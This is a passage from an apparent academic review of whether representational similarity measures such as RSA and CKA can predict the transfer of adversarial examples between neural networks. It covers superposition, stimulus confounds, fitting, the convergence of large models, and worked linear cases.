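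Next they trained pairs of networks with a penalty on that linear relationship. The penalty is essentially −log(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation in one network's features that a linear regression on the other's can explain. It grows without limit as R² approaches 1. In an example with each network's features reduced to one dimension, R² fell from 0.991 to 0.605. Transfer fell considerably for both attack methods and both architectures they tried, though less for larger changes to the image. Average accuracy on clean images went from 94.5% to 95.4% for convolutional networks and from 98.2% to 96.2% for fully connected ones, so the drop in transfer didn't come from making the classifiers much less accurate.

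This is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation would be, but it doesn't establish which kind of similarity matters. The penalty may have pushed the networks towards different non-robust features, as Wiedeman and Wang suspect, or made their gradients point in different directions. And because their ordinary pairs all had nearly the same high similarity, the similarity score could hardly have identified the ones with the most transfer.

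Springer and colleagues instead varied the source's adversarial training, which teaches a network on attacked images so that it learns to resist them. They used versions of ResNet-50 trained to resist changes of different sizes, and built attacks meant to make the target give one particular wrong answer out of a thousand. The table shows how often these attacks worked with a budget of 16/255 and the team's preferred way of building them. A robustness of 0 means ordinary training.

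| Target | Source robustness 0 | Source robustness 0.1 | Source robustness 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 45.9% | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Xception and VGG16 are convolutional networks, like the source. ViT and CLIP are transformers, and CLIP learned to match images with captions instead of sorting them into the thousand classes. Using a slightly robust source made the attacks more effective in every case, but further robustness made them less effective. Springer and colleagues think a slightly robust network still uses many of the features ordinary networks use, while a very robust one ignores too many of them.

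Springer and colleagues also tested the features directly by altering an image until the source model's last layer before the readout responded to it almost as it did to a second image. They then measured how similarly the target model responded to the two images. With VGG16 as the target, the average cosine similarity between the two responses was 0.333 for an ordinary source, 0.528 for a slightly robust one and 0.333 for the most robust one. They conclude that ordinary networks may share few features, and that transfer between them may depend on a small number of especially vulnerable features.

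This is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect linear relationship that Wiedeman and Wang found. Their digit task was much easier and the two networks in each pair had the same architecture, which may fully explain the discrepancy. But the tests also differ. A regression across many images mostly reflects the large differences between those images, while Springer and colleagues measured whether a small, deliberate change in one network had the same effect in another.

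### Crowded representations

Much of the recent theory concerns superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. Because the directions overlap, activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference is usually harmless because few features are active at once, but an attacker can slightly activate many features so that the interference adds up.

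Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, using toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Gorton and Lewis could not manipulate superposition in a real image network, so they measured it indirectly in ResNet18 and found only that robust versions seemed to have less.

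They also reinterpret the experiment with mislabelled images. In their view, the small changes contain overlapping pieces of features that are useful in their own right, so the networks could learn from them even if the data contained no special class of fragile patterns.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) apply superposition to transfer in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their simplest task, a network receives evidence for several classes and has to name the class with the most, but the evidence must pass through a layer with fewer units than classes. Let vᵢ be the direction in that layer for evidence about class i. In these networks the readout for each class points in nearly the same direction as its evidence. To push the answer from class j to class k, the best change to the evidence for class i is then proportional to

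vᵢ · vₖ − vᵢ · vⱼ.

To change a network's answer from class j to class k, the attacker adds evidence for any class whose direction points towards k's and away from j's, even if that class is unrelated to both. The changes made by standard attacks had a cosine similarity to this predicted change of 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 units and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 units, compared with about zero for random changes. As the directions became more similarly arranged across networks, transfer rose from 5% to 98%.

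Correlations in the data influence the arrangement, so networks trained on similar data tend to arrive at similar ones. Transfer alone is therefore hard to use to distinguish superposition from the account by Ilyas and colleagues, since both predict more transfer between models with similar training data. Stevinson and colleagues regard the two accounts as complementary and claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability. They also found the predicted structure in attacks on vision transformers, but the 98% figure comes from the synthetic networks.

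*Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks transfer well between adversarially trained models because these models rely on the same meaningful regions of an image. Ordinary models tend to rely on smaller regions that vary more from model to model, though attacks can still transfer strongly between closely related ones such as ViT-Tiny and ViT-Base. Making every model in a group more robust could therefore give them more shared weaknesses, even as each becomes harder to attack directly.

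### What a similarity score would have to compare

If the gradient account is right, a score for predicting transfer should measure the angle between the two models' input gradients, averaged over a set of images. This angle can be computed without running any attacks. The loss depends on the model's answer, so the gradient also reflects the readout, which RSA leaves out. The linear explanation leads to the same measure, because the gradient of a linear model points along its weights.

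If non-robust features cause transfer, the main problem is the choice of stimuli. A photograph of a cat differs from one of a ship in both robust and non-robust features, so two models could get a high RSA score from the robust ones alone. Slightly altered copies of the same photograph would be more informative. The decorrelation experiment suggests using a regression between layers, but Wiedeman and Wang note that this is reliable only with far more images than units.

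Superposition is the most favourable account for RSA. In the synthetic task, suppose that each stimulus contains evidence for only one class and that all the directions have the same length. If dᵢⱼ is the Euclidean distance between the responses to stimuli i and j, the formula for the best attack becomes

(dᵢⱼ² − dᵢₖ²)/2.

The RDM then determines the best attack, so two networks with identical RDMs have identical best attacks. Rotating the whole arrangement does not change these attacks, though *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* points out that it would matter for an attack on the internal activity itself. However, real photographs activate many features at once, and nobody has a set of stimuli that isolates each feature of a large network.

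Even a well-chosen similarity score may predict transfer better for one attack than for another. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compared two attacks on systems that detect faked images. Having the same underlying architecture in the source and target mattered more for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for the other.

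## Similar geometry without similar computation

According to premise 2, two systems with a high similarity score use the same features in the same way. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) constructed several exceptions in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. In each of their four studies, they knew what at least one of the systems was responding to because they had chosen its equations or training data.

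### Distance and angle

The first study needs no neural network. Each object is a point on a plane, and its two coordinates stand for two properties of the object. One system judges how similar two objects x and y are by the distance between the points, and the other by the angle between them as seen from the origin:

κ₁(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

κ₂(x, y) = x · y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The constant σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. These functions are kernels, which give the similarity between a system's responses to two inputs without calculating the responses. The first system maps each point into a space with infinitely many dimensions, while the second only moves it onto a circle around the origin.

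Dujmović and colleagues drew 50 birds around the point (1, 8) and 50 bicycles around (8, 1). The centres of the two clusters are 9.9 units apart, and the angle between them is about 76 degrees. Birds are therefore close to other birds and far from bicycles by both distance and angle, so the two systems' similarity tables were highly correlated. They then drew dogs around (1, 1) and aeroplanes around (8, 8). These centres are also 9.9 units apart, but they lie in the same direction from the origin, so the angle between them is zero. The correlation between the tables was then low, although neither system had changed.

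The high score for birds and bicycles is a mimic effect, in which two systems that use different features get a high RSA score because of the stimuli. The drop for dogs and aeroplanes is a modulation effect, a change in the score of the same two systems when the stimuli change. A second-order confound causes the mimic effect. In such a confound, two different features have correlated pairwise distances across the stimulus set. An ordinary confound is weaker. If every dog in a set of photographs stands on grass and every cat on carpet, the background predicts the animal, but the distances between backgrounds need not match the distances between animals.

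Suppose someone adds a bright pixel to each picture in the earlier example, in column 1 for the dog, 2 for the cat, 7 for the plane and 9 for the ship. A system that responds only to the pixel's column has distances of 1 for dog–cat, 2 for plane–ship and 5 to 8 for the other pairs. Its Spearman correlation with system A, which ignores the pixel, is 0.82. If the cat and the plane swap columns, the correlation falls to −0.46. The pixel identifies every picture in both layouts, but only the first layout happens to give similar things nearby columns.

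### A network that reads one pixel

The second study applied the same method to real networks. Dujmović and colleagues trained the image network VGG-16 to sort CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes, then measured the distances between the classes in its last convolutional layer. They then changed one pixel in every photograph, at a position that depended only on the class. They chose ten layouts of these positions in which the distances between pixels had a rank correlation above 0.90 with the class distances in the original network. For comparison, they chose ten layouts with a correlation near zero and ten with a negative correlation. They trained new copies of VGG-16 on the photographs marked with these layouts.

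All the networks trained on marked photographs classified them perfectly, but their accuracy fell to about chance on unmarked ones. The normal network did equally well on both, so it was ignoring the marking pixel. The two kinds of network therefore relied on different features. The evidence for this is unusually strong because it comes from changing the feature and observing the networks' answers.

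The RSA scores depended on the layout. On marked photographs, networks trained with the matching layout scored close to the noise ceiling, which means their RSA scores with the normal network were about as high as another normally trained network's would be. Networks trained with the other two layouts scored much lower. On unmarked photographs, all three kinds of network scored low.

Ordinary features left over from pretraining probably don't explain the matching networks' high score. These networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they could have kept ordinary features while only their readouts relied on the pixel. But the networks with the other layouts had the same start and the same training, so they should have scored high too if those features were the explanation.

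The choice of test images probably contributed to the high similarity scores. Dujmović and colleagues calculated the scores from 50 photographs, five per class, chosen because the network's responses to them were typical of the class. Of the 1,225 possible pairs of photographs, 1,125 combine different classes, so the scores mostly measure how the classes are arranged. More varied photographs within each class might have revealed more of the difference between the networks. The two networks are still a counterexample to premise 2, since selecting typical images is legitimate in an RSA study.

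Restoring the original pixel reduces the pixel-reading network to guessing and leaves the normal network unharmed, as the accuracy results confirm. Moving the pixel in a photograph of a dog to the position for ships should make the pixel-reading network classify it as a ship, while the normal network still classifies it as a dog. Covering the dog with a grey square and leaving the pixel alone should make the normal network fail but not the pixel-reading one. Dujmović and colleagues did not test these last two changes or run any standard adversarial attacks. Even so, a developer who used the near-ceiling score to predict shared failures would have been badly wrong about the simplest attack on the pixel-reading network.

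### Matching a brain with a patch

The third study replaced the normal network with responses that other researchers had recorded in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques viewing 3,200 images from eight categories. Dujmović and colleagues added a five-by-five-pixel white patch to each image and arranged the patches to match the distances between categories in the monkeys' responses. They used a patch because the networks struggled to learn from a single pixel with so few images. They also trained these networks from scratch to rule out features left over from ImageNet training.

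The patch-reading networks had RSA scores with macaque cortex as high as those of a network trained on ImageNet and then on the unaltered images, but they were near chance at classifying images without the patch. Networks with unrelated or reversed layouts again scored much lower. The main scores compared tables of only 28 category distances, but comparing the full tables of distances between all 3,200 images gave qualitatively similar results.

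This design is awkward because the monkeys saw the images without patches, so the brain and the network responded to slightly different stimuli. In an ordinary RSA study, both would receive the same images, and the confound would have to be something already in those images. The patch stands in for such a feature, but the study doesn't identify a natural one.

All three studies also share a more general weakness: the researchers arranged the confound to produce the match, and natural features might rarely line up so well. The fourth study addresses this by using the 92 images from the 2008 comparison of monkeys and people, along with 818 similar images for training. The images divide into animate and inanimate objects, and the animate ones into humans and animals, each with faces and bodies. Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels by hand in five layouts that followed this hierarchy, without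 consulting the brain data. For instance, pixels for animate things were closer to one another than to pixels for inanimate things.

Networks that used these pixels matched human inferior temporal cortex as well as networks trained on ordinary images did. The match was significantly worse when each category's pixel had a random position, so placing the pixels according to the category hierarchy was enough to produce the closer match. Many natural features could follow the same hierarchy, since dogs resemble cats more than they resemble ships in shape, colour and texture. A system that uses only texture and a system that uses only shape could therefore get a high similarity score.

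Dujmović and colleagues conclude that mistaking a high score for a shared mechanism is probable, not just possible. The fourth study supports a weaker conclusion, because it shows that a feature that follows the hierarchy would produce a high score, but not how often two real systems rely on different features of this kind. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish whether such confounds explain the similarities in published studies. The four studies refute premise 2 as a general rule, but not the statistical version of the argument.

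### Features that barely affect the score

Another problem, besides second-order confounds, is that a feature can be essential to a system's answers and still contribute very little to its representational geometry. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether four other digits added up to an odd number.

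The networks learned to report both features perfectly on new lists, and each feature determined exactly one output. Yet the easy feature explained far more of the variation in the layer just before the output. A plot of the two strongest directions in that layer showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no separation by the hard one. The imbalance grew while the networks were learning the hard feature.

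The gap arises partly because the networks learned the easy feature first, almost immediately. When Lampinen and colleagues taught the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. It also arises because a hard feature can be computed in more ways. For example, a network can compute "exactly one of X and Y" as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X", and the two methods produce different intermediate patterns of activity. When they counted every pattern in the four relevant digits and also taught the hard feature first, the gap disappeared. Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in language and vision tasks, though some combinations of architecture, optimizer and task weakened or reversed them.

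A simple calculation shows what this could do to a similarity score. Suppose each network computes one easy feature and one hard feature, that all features are independent, and that the easy one accounts for 90% of the variation in the network's representation. (The 90% is an assumption for the sake of the example.) If two networks share the easy feature but compute different hard ones, their linear CKA is

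(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.99.

If they share the hard feature but compute different easy ones, it is

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.01.

So representational similarity can be very low between networks that do the same hard task and very high between networks that do different hard tasks. In the first case, both networks might make the same mistakes on the hard task despite their low score. The second case is another exception to premise 2, even without a confound in the stimuli. The two networks share a feature, but half of their answers depend on features they don't share.

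### Fitting hides differences between models

So far, the comparisons have used each system's responses as they are. Neuroscientists often reweight a network's features first, so that they predict brain activity or behaviour as well as possible. This is reasonable because a network might contain the right features in the wrong proportions, as the easy and hard features suggest, and because people's brains also differ from one another. But reweighting also makes it harder to tell networks apart.

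In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well, After Training and Fitting*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) compared nine networks with different architectures. After training and fitting, all nine matched the same brain region well, so a good match can't show which of them, if any, works as the brain does. A defender of premise 2 could reply that the networks use the same features despite their different designs. Brain data alone can't settle this, because nobody knows the right answer in advance.

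Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, ran a test in which the right answer was known. They fitted 20 image networks to about 4.5 million human judgments, in each of which a person saw three photographs of objects and picked the odd one out. Each network was fitted with a linear transformation, which can reweight and mix all its features. A fitted network predicts that people will leave out the photograph outside the most similar pair. People often disagree on these judgments, and even the majority choice of the other participants predicts one person's answer only 67.8% of the time, so they added enough randomness to make the networks' choices as variable as people's.

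Next, one fitted network generated artificial judgments, standing in for the human population. All 20 networks, including the one that had generated the judgments, were then fitted from scratch to these judgments and tested on new photographs. If predictive accuracy identifies the right model, the network that generated the judgments should predict them most accurately. Each network served as the generator 30 times, which made 600 simulations for each amount of data.

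With a few thousand judgments, the comparison picked the network that had generated them less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. With 100,000, a large experiment by ordinary standards, it picked the right network less than half the time. Even with 4.2 million judgments, the figure stayed below 80%. The errors were systematic, since the comparison often picked a version of CLIP when another network had generated the data. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights did not help. Identifying the general kind of network was not much easier. In a larger set of 30 models, the model picked had the same kind of training objective as the generator only 73.7% of the time.

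The networks whose geometry changed most during fitting tended to be the hardest to identify. Avitan and Golan also found that less flexible fitting made the right network easier to identify but predicted human judgments less well. Their results concern choices among photographs, and they caution that the problem could be more or less severe for brain recordings. In real experiments, the brain is not one of the candidates, so even the best available model may be wrong.

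The lesson for predicting failures between two artificial networks is fairly narrow, because RSA needs no fitting and unfitted scores do better at this sort of identification. Avitan and Golan describe earlier work by Han and colleagues in which CKA always ranked the true network first when it was among the candidates. When it was absent, CKA scores did not reliably show whether it was a convolutional network or a transformer. Comparing two unfamiliar models is closer to this second case.

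### Do large models converge?

Perhaps the counterexamples matter less for large, capable models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their training data, objectives or type of input. One reason it gives is that each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer are possible for models that can do many tasks. If this is right, a high similarity score between two large models would be better evidence of shared features than a high score between two small ones.

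Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models and found that those that performed well on more tasks were more similar to one another. They also compared image models with language models by giving the image models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, giving the language models the captions, and computing the mutual nearest-neighbor score with ten neighbors. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with image models. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) also found that vision and language models converge on distinctions of meaning that match human judgments.

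Several teams have since re-examined this evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out two ways larger models can score higher by chance. First, wider layers raise the CKA score of unrelated responses, as the earlier examples with random numbers showed. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models give them more pairs to compare, which raises the highest score even if none of the layers are related.

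To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing of pictures and captions, find the highest score across all layers again, and repeat this 200 times in their tests on artificial data. The threshold τ is the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed. The calibrated score is then

max[(s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0],

where s is the original score. If s is 0.5 and τ is 0.3, for example, the calibrated score is 0.29. A perfect match still scores 1, and anything below the threshold scores 0.

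The CKA score between language and image models had a correlation with the language model's capability ranking of 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. The corresponding correlation for the mutual nearest-neighbor score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which items are close together but not on the overall arrangement of distances.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) disputes the second half of that conclusion. The threshold for CKA tends to come from the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which need not be the pair with the highest real score. If chance scores rise faster than real ones as models grow, calibration can erase or reverse a trend. The table gives the rank correlation between model size and CKA score with image models in four families of language models.

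| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any family. However, when they left out a step that limits extreme activity values, the trend in the middle layers of the BLOOMZ family went from 0.70 to −1.00. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA results are also based on three model sizes each. It is hard to draw any conclusion about overall convergence from a trend that depends so heavily on these details.

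The nearest-neighbour evidence has a different limitation, which is that it comes from a small set of items. Among 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and some are not very close. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the set to 15 million items, and the overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger set, the nearest neighbour of a car might be another car in the same pose for an image model, but a caption about the same make of car for a language model. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the enlarged sets. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% instead of the nearest ten, the overlap between images and text did not fall.

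Shi and colleagues reply that part of the collapse comes from a change of scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger set. In their own test, increasing the number of images 64-fold reduced the median overlap between image and language models by about 90%. The slopes they report imply a fall of roughly 60% for pairs of image models, and almost none for copies of one language model trained from different random starts. So even image models match each other less closely on fine distinctions than on coarse ones, and adversarial changes are usually very small.

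Koepke and colleagues also used detailed captions for ImageNet photographs. With CKA, agreement between image and language models was 83% to 92% of the agreement between image models, but with RSA it was only 51% to 58%. They attribute the gap to fine structure, which affects RSA more. That explanation doesn't fully fit their results, since the RSA figure within single classes was 77% to 85%, well above the figure for all the photographs together.

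They also reported that agreement with image models had stopped rising among the newest language models, at least when they ranked the models by reasoning and knowledge tests. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that the correlation between a language model's score on a general knowledge test and its agreement with an image model was 0.46 with short, noisy captions from Wikipedia and 0.66 with careful human descriptions. Calibration did not change the 0.66 correlation. Agreement had no significant correlation with performance on mathematics problems. The best pairs of image and language models had an overlap above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

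The re-tests support some real convergence in how capable models group things, especially among models that take the same kind of input, but premise 2 requires more than that. Calibration by shuffling removes agreement due to chance, but not second-order confounds. The pixel-reading network would pass the test easily, because its distances match those of the normal network and shuffling the photographs would destroy the match. Agreement between images and captions also has to come from fairly abstract properties, such as what objects are present. A language model given the caption "a dog on a beach" never receives the pixels that an attacker would alter, so its similarity to an image model can't show that the two would respond alike to the alteration.

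### Repairing the comparison

One remedy is to choose better stimuli. A single set of unmarked photographs was enough to expose the pixel-reading networks. Dujmović and colleagues recommend comparing systems on a wider range of datasets and running experiments that vary one feature while holding others fixed. For example, showing both systems shapes with mismatched textures could reveal which property each one follows. Avitan and Golan favour choosing stimuli on which the candidate models disagree, since ordinary photographs may be equally easy for every model.

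This would make a high score more informative. If two systems still match after researchers have separated shape from texture, a confound between those two features can't explain the match. But it is hard to know which features to separate. Photographs contain a huge number of them, and the ones that matter for adversarial attacks may be patterns that no person would think to vary. Premise 2 could instead require a high score on every possible set of stimuli, but then nobody could show that two models meet it.

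Another remedy, proposed in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, is to use regression to remove the similarity that the inputs already have, so that two systems don't score as similar merely for preserving it. This helps when researchers can measure the relevant similarity. It would probably not catch the pixel-reading network if they measured input similarity pixel by pixel. Two marked photographs differ at the two marked positions however far apart those positions are, so the measure would not reflect the distances that the network had learned. Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical method that can completely remove unknown confounds.

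A more radical reply is that the geometry is what matters, and that looking for shared features behind it is a mistake. Holists in philosophy think a mental state gets its meaning from its relations to other states. On this view, two systems with the same pattern of distances have the same representation by definition, even if one responds to shape and the other to texture. A practical argument for the reply is that later stages of a brain or network receive only the activity, not the stimulus, and the geometry of that activity determines what a linear readout could extract.

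Dujmović and colleagues answer that most psychologists and neuroscientists want to know which properties of the world a system responds to, and they can't learn this from geometry alone. Someone interested only in geometry can ignore this objection but still has to specify which stimuli count, because the same two networks can match on one set and not on another. The view also doesn't help predict failures. It makes something like premise 2 true by definition, so the prediction depends entirely on premise 3. On marked photographs, the normal network and the pixel-reading network would then have nearly the same representation, but changing one pixel would still make only one of them fail.

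## What a similarity score leaves open about vulnerability

Even if two systems respond to a set of stimuli with the same geometry, Premise 3 is still needed to infer shared failures from similar processing. Three pairs of very small systems show where the loose reading of that premise fails.

### Three worked cases

In the first pair of systems, every stimulus has three properties, x₁, x₂ and x₃, but x₃ is zero in all the stimuli the researcher presents. Each system has two units. System A's units compute (x₁, x₂), and System B's compute (x₁, x₂ + 10x₃). Both systems answer "yes" if the second unit is positive and "no" if it is negative. While x₃ is zero, the two systems respond identically, so the RSA score is 1, and any other similarity score would also show no difference.

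For a stimulus with x₂ = 1, lowering x₃ by 0.2 drops B's second unit from 1 to −1 and flips B's answer, while A's response stays the same. The smallest attack on A lowers x₂ by slightly more than 1, and this flips B as well. Attacks on A therefore transfer to B, but B also has a weakness that A lacks.

A better set of stimuli would expose the difference here, but this is much harder with photographs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an attacker can change it in 150,528 independent directions, while a set of 10,000 photographs varies along at most 9,999 of them. A linear system could respond to the other 140,000 or so in any way without changing its RSA score. Real networks are not linear, and training probably restricts their responses in those directions somewhat, but the stimuli don't restrict them.

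Both systems in the second pair represent every possible input as (x₁, x₂), and both have to separate a class at (1, 1) from a class at (−1, −1). A classifies by the sign of x₁ and B by the sign of x₂, which works equally well. If an attacker shifts x₁ by −1.5, a stimulus at (1, 1) moves to (−0.5, 1), and only A misclassifies it. Because the systems differ only in the readout, their RDMs are identical for any set of stimuli, so adding stimuli can't reveal the difference, even if they include attacked ones.

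Harvey and Lipshutz (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, help to explain the gap. They show that CKA measures how well the best linear readouts of two systems agree, averaged over many possible tasks. A system under attack, however, has one particular readout, which may not be the best one for its task. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) adds that RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance were never intended to establish that two systems share a mechanism.

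The third pair shows the opposite error, a reduced similarity score for two systems that fail on the same inputs. A computes (x₁, x₂) and answers by the sign of x₁ + 2x₂. B is a copy of A with the first unit's response made 100 times larger and its readout weight 100 times smaller. The two systems give the same answer to every input, so every attack on the input transfers. For the four stimuli (±1, ±1), A's squared distances are 4 when two stimuli differ in one property and 8 when they differ in both. B's are 4 when the stimuli differ only in x₂, 40,000 when they differ only in x₁, and 40,004 when they differ in both. The Pearson correlation between these RDMs is 0.5, compared with 1 for two unaltered copies of A. Spearman's correlation is 0.87 and linear CKA is 0.71.

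The table also gives the cosine between the two systems' output gradients, which the gradient account of transfer would use.

| Difference between A and B | RSA score | Cosine between gradients | Transfer of attacks on the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only B responds to x₃ | 1 | 0.10 | From A to B, but changes to x₃ fool only B |
| A reads x₁ and B reads x₂ | 1 | 0 | None if the attack changes only one property |
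| B has a rescaled unit | 0.5 | 1 | Complete |

The only pair that shares every failure has the lowest RSA score. A defender of premise 3 could object that the first two pairs don't use the same features in the same way, since x₃ affects only B's answers and the two readouts pick out different properties. That is correct if "use" covers all inputs and includes the readout. But then a perfect score is no evidence of shared use, so premise 2 fails instead and the forecast is still wrong.

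### One function, many representations

Hand-built pairs show only that such mismatches are possible. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much freedom a task leaves for a network's representation. They studied two-layer linear networks, which multiply an input x by one table of weights, W₁, to get the hidden response, and multiply that by a second table, W₂, to get the answer:

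ŷ = W₂W₁x.

The network's output depends only on the product W₂W₁. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ therefore changes the hidden responses but not the output. The rescaled unit is a special case in which Q stretches one direction by 100.

Braun and colleagues derived equations for every set of weights that fits given training examples with the least possible error, regardless of how a network might reach those weights. The equations leave the hidden responses almost unrestricted. In one demonstration, they chose weights that correctly placed items in a hierarchy but produced hidden responses that formed the shape of an elephant when plotted as points. The table of similarities between these responses was highly structured but did not reflect the hierarchy.

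Networks can also share a representation but compute different functions, because changing W₂ alters the answers but not the hidden responses. To test how this affects RSA, Braun and colleagues recorded the scores of pairs of networks as the networks moved randomly through the set of solutions. When representations were unrestricted, the scores fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function.

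The link returns if the networks also have to withstand a certain kind of noise. Suppose first that random noise of variance σ² disturbs the inputs. The expected error is then

(σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖² + a constant.

A linear network's sensitivity to input noise depends only on the product of its weight matrices, so the network can be as robust to that noise as possible and still have almost any hidden representation. The same is true of adversarial changes, since their effect on the network's output also depends only on that product. Good performance on new data doesn't determine the representation either.

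Now suppose that noise disturbs the weights instead. With suitable scaling, and with P training inputs collected in a table X, the expected error is

(‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²)/2P + a constant.

This penalises large hidden responses and large readout weights separately. In the example with the rescaled unit, the sum in brackets is 13 for A and about 40,008 for B, so noise in the weights would harm B far more. Braun and colleagues prove that, for a given task, the networks most robust to this noise all have the same table of similarities, which the training data determine completely. Two such networks that compute the same function therefore get a perfect RSA score.

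Networks with the smallest possible weights also have a unique table of similarities, but it generally differs from the table for networks that best withstand noise in the weights. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore score below 1 if one is of the first kind and the other is of the second. RSA is easiest to interpret when researchers know that the same pressures shaped both networks, but they rarely know this about a brain or a downloaded model.

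Robustness to noise in the weights would not remove the extra weakness in the first worked case. The penalty on the hidden responses is computed only on the training inputs, and x₃ is zero in all of them, so B's weight of 10 on x₃ adds nothing to it. Input noise would expose the weakness, because it can make x₃ vary. If both systems had to output +1 for one class and −1 for the other, input noise would also lead them to the same readout, the average of x₁ and x₂, because that solution withstands the noise best. So even in a linear network, a similarity score is a good guide to shared failures only under fairly demanding conditions. Nonlinear networks are less predictable, and robust image classifiers can have similar representations but give different answers.

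Braun and colleagues could not derive such complete results for nonlinear networks, but their experiments suggest the same conclusion. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then changed its weights until the hidden responses to 1,024 training images together looked like a picture of two elephants. They required the network to give every training image the same label as before.

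They also changed networks in four ways that preserve their answers exactly. The first traded the size of a unit's response against its readout weight, as in the third worked case. This works because the units were ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass other inputs on unchanged. The second added units with no influence on the answer, and the third duplicated units and halved their readout weights. The fourth altered the weights on input directions that never vary in the data, which is how B differs from A in the first worked case. Random noise in the inputs harmed only the networks with the fourth change, while noise in the weights did extra harm only to networks with the other three.

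Symmetries in the stimuli can have a similar effect, for example when a set includes the mirror image of every picture. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) shows that such symmetries produce families of representations that serve the same function but have different tables of similarities, because they are not, in general, rotations of one another.

### Do hard tasks remove the freedom?

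Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that hard tasks leave networks much less room to differ. Their theorems apply to networks that have no superfluous units and need their units' nonlinear responses. If a linear map plus a constant turns the final layer of one such network into that of another, then the distinct units in every earlier layer also match one to one, apart from their scale, except for a vanishingly small set of weights.

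If two minimal networks disagreed at some layer in a way that no linear map could fix, the next nonlinear step would carry the disagreement forward, and eventually their answers would differ. So if their answers agree, their earlier layers must also match up to a linear map. Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version, in which a small enough mismatch at the end limits the share of earlier units that can be badly matched.

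If trained networks resemble this, elephants in the hidden layer are unusual, and similar answers usually come from similar units. That would make the statistical version of the argument more plausible for capable models. But the theorem lets us infer representation from function, and forecasting shared failures requires the reverse inference. The theorem also covers only inputs that belong to the task, so two networks could match unit for unit on every natural photograph and still respond differently to one that an attacker has altered.

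A perfect match between units also does not guarantee a high RSA score. One network might contain a single copy of a unit and another fifty, which changes the distances between responses but need not change any answer. Yamins and Nayebi show that such redundancy can make the RDMs of functionally equivalent networks arbitrarily different, and that CKA has the same problem. They propose removing the redundant part before comparing networks, because their theorems hold for the core that remains.

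Yamins and Nayebi also predict that among networks that perform well, linear regression from one network to another should track behaviour better than RSA or CKA. An earlier study by Bo and colleagues found the opposite, which Yamins and Nayebi attribute to the many random, poorly performing networks in its sample. Nobody has tested the prediction on a suitable set of networks. It is also unknown whether trained networks, let alone brains, are close enough to minimal for the theorems to apply.

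### Attacks on inputs and attacks on activity

Two networks that compute the same function are vulnerable to the same attacks on the input, as in the third worked case, but not to all the same attacks on internal activity. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta and colleagues prove both points for a network with representation φ(x), readout w and output w · φ(x). A second network has representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and readout Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Q and Q⁻¹ cancel when the output is computed, so the two networks give identical outputs for every input, attacked or not.

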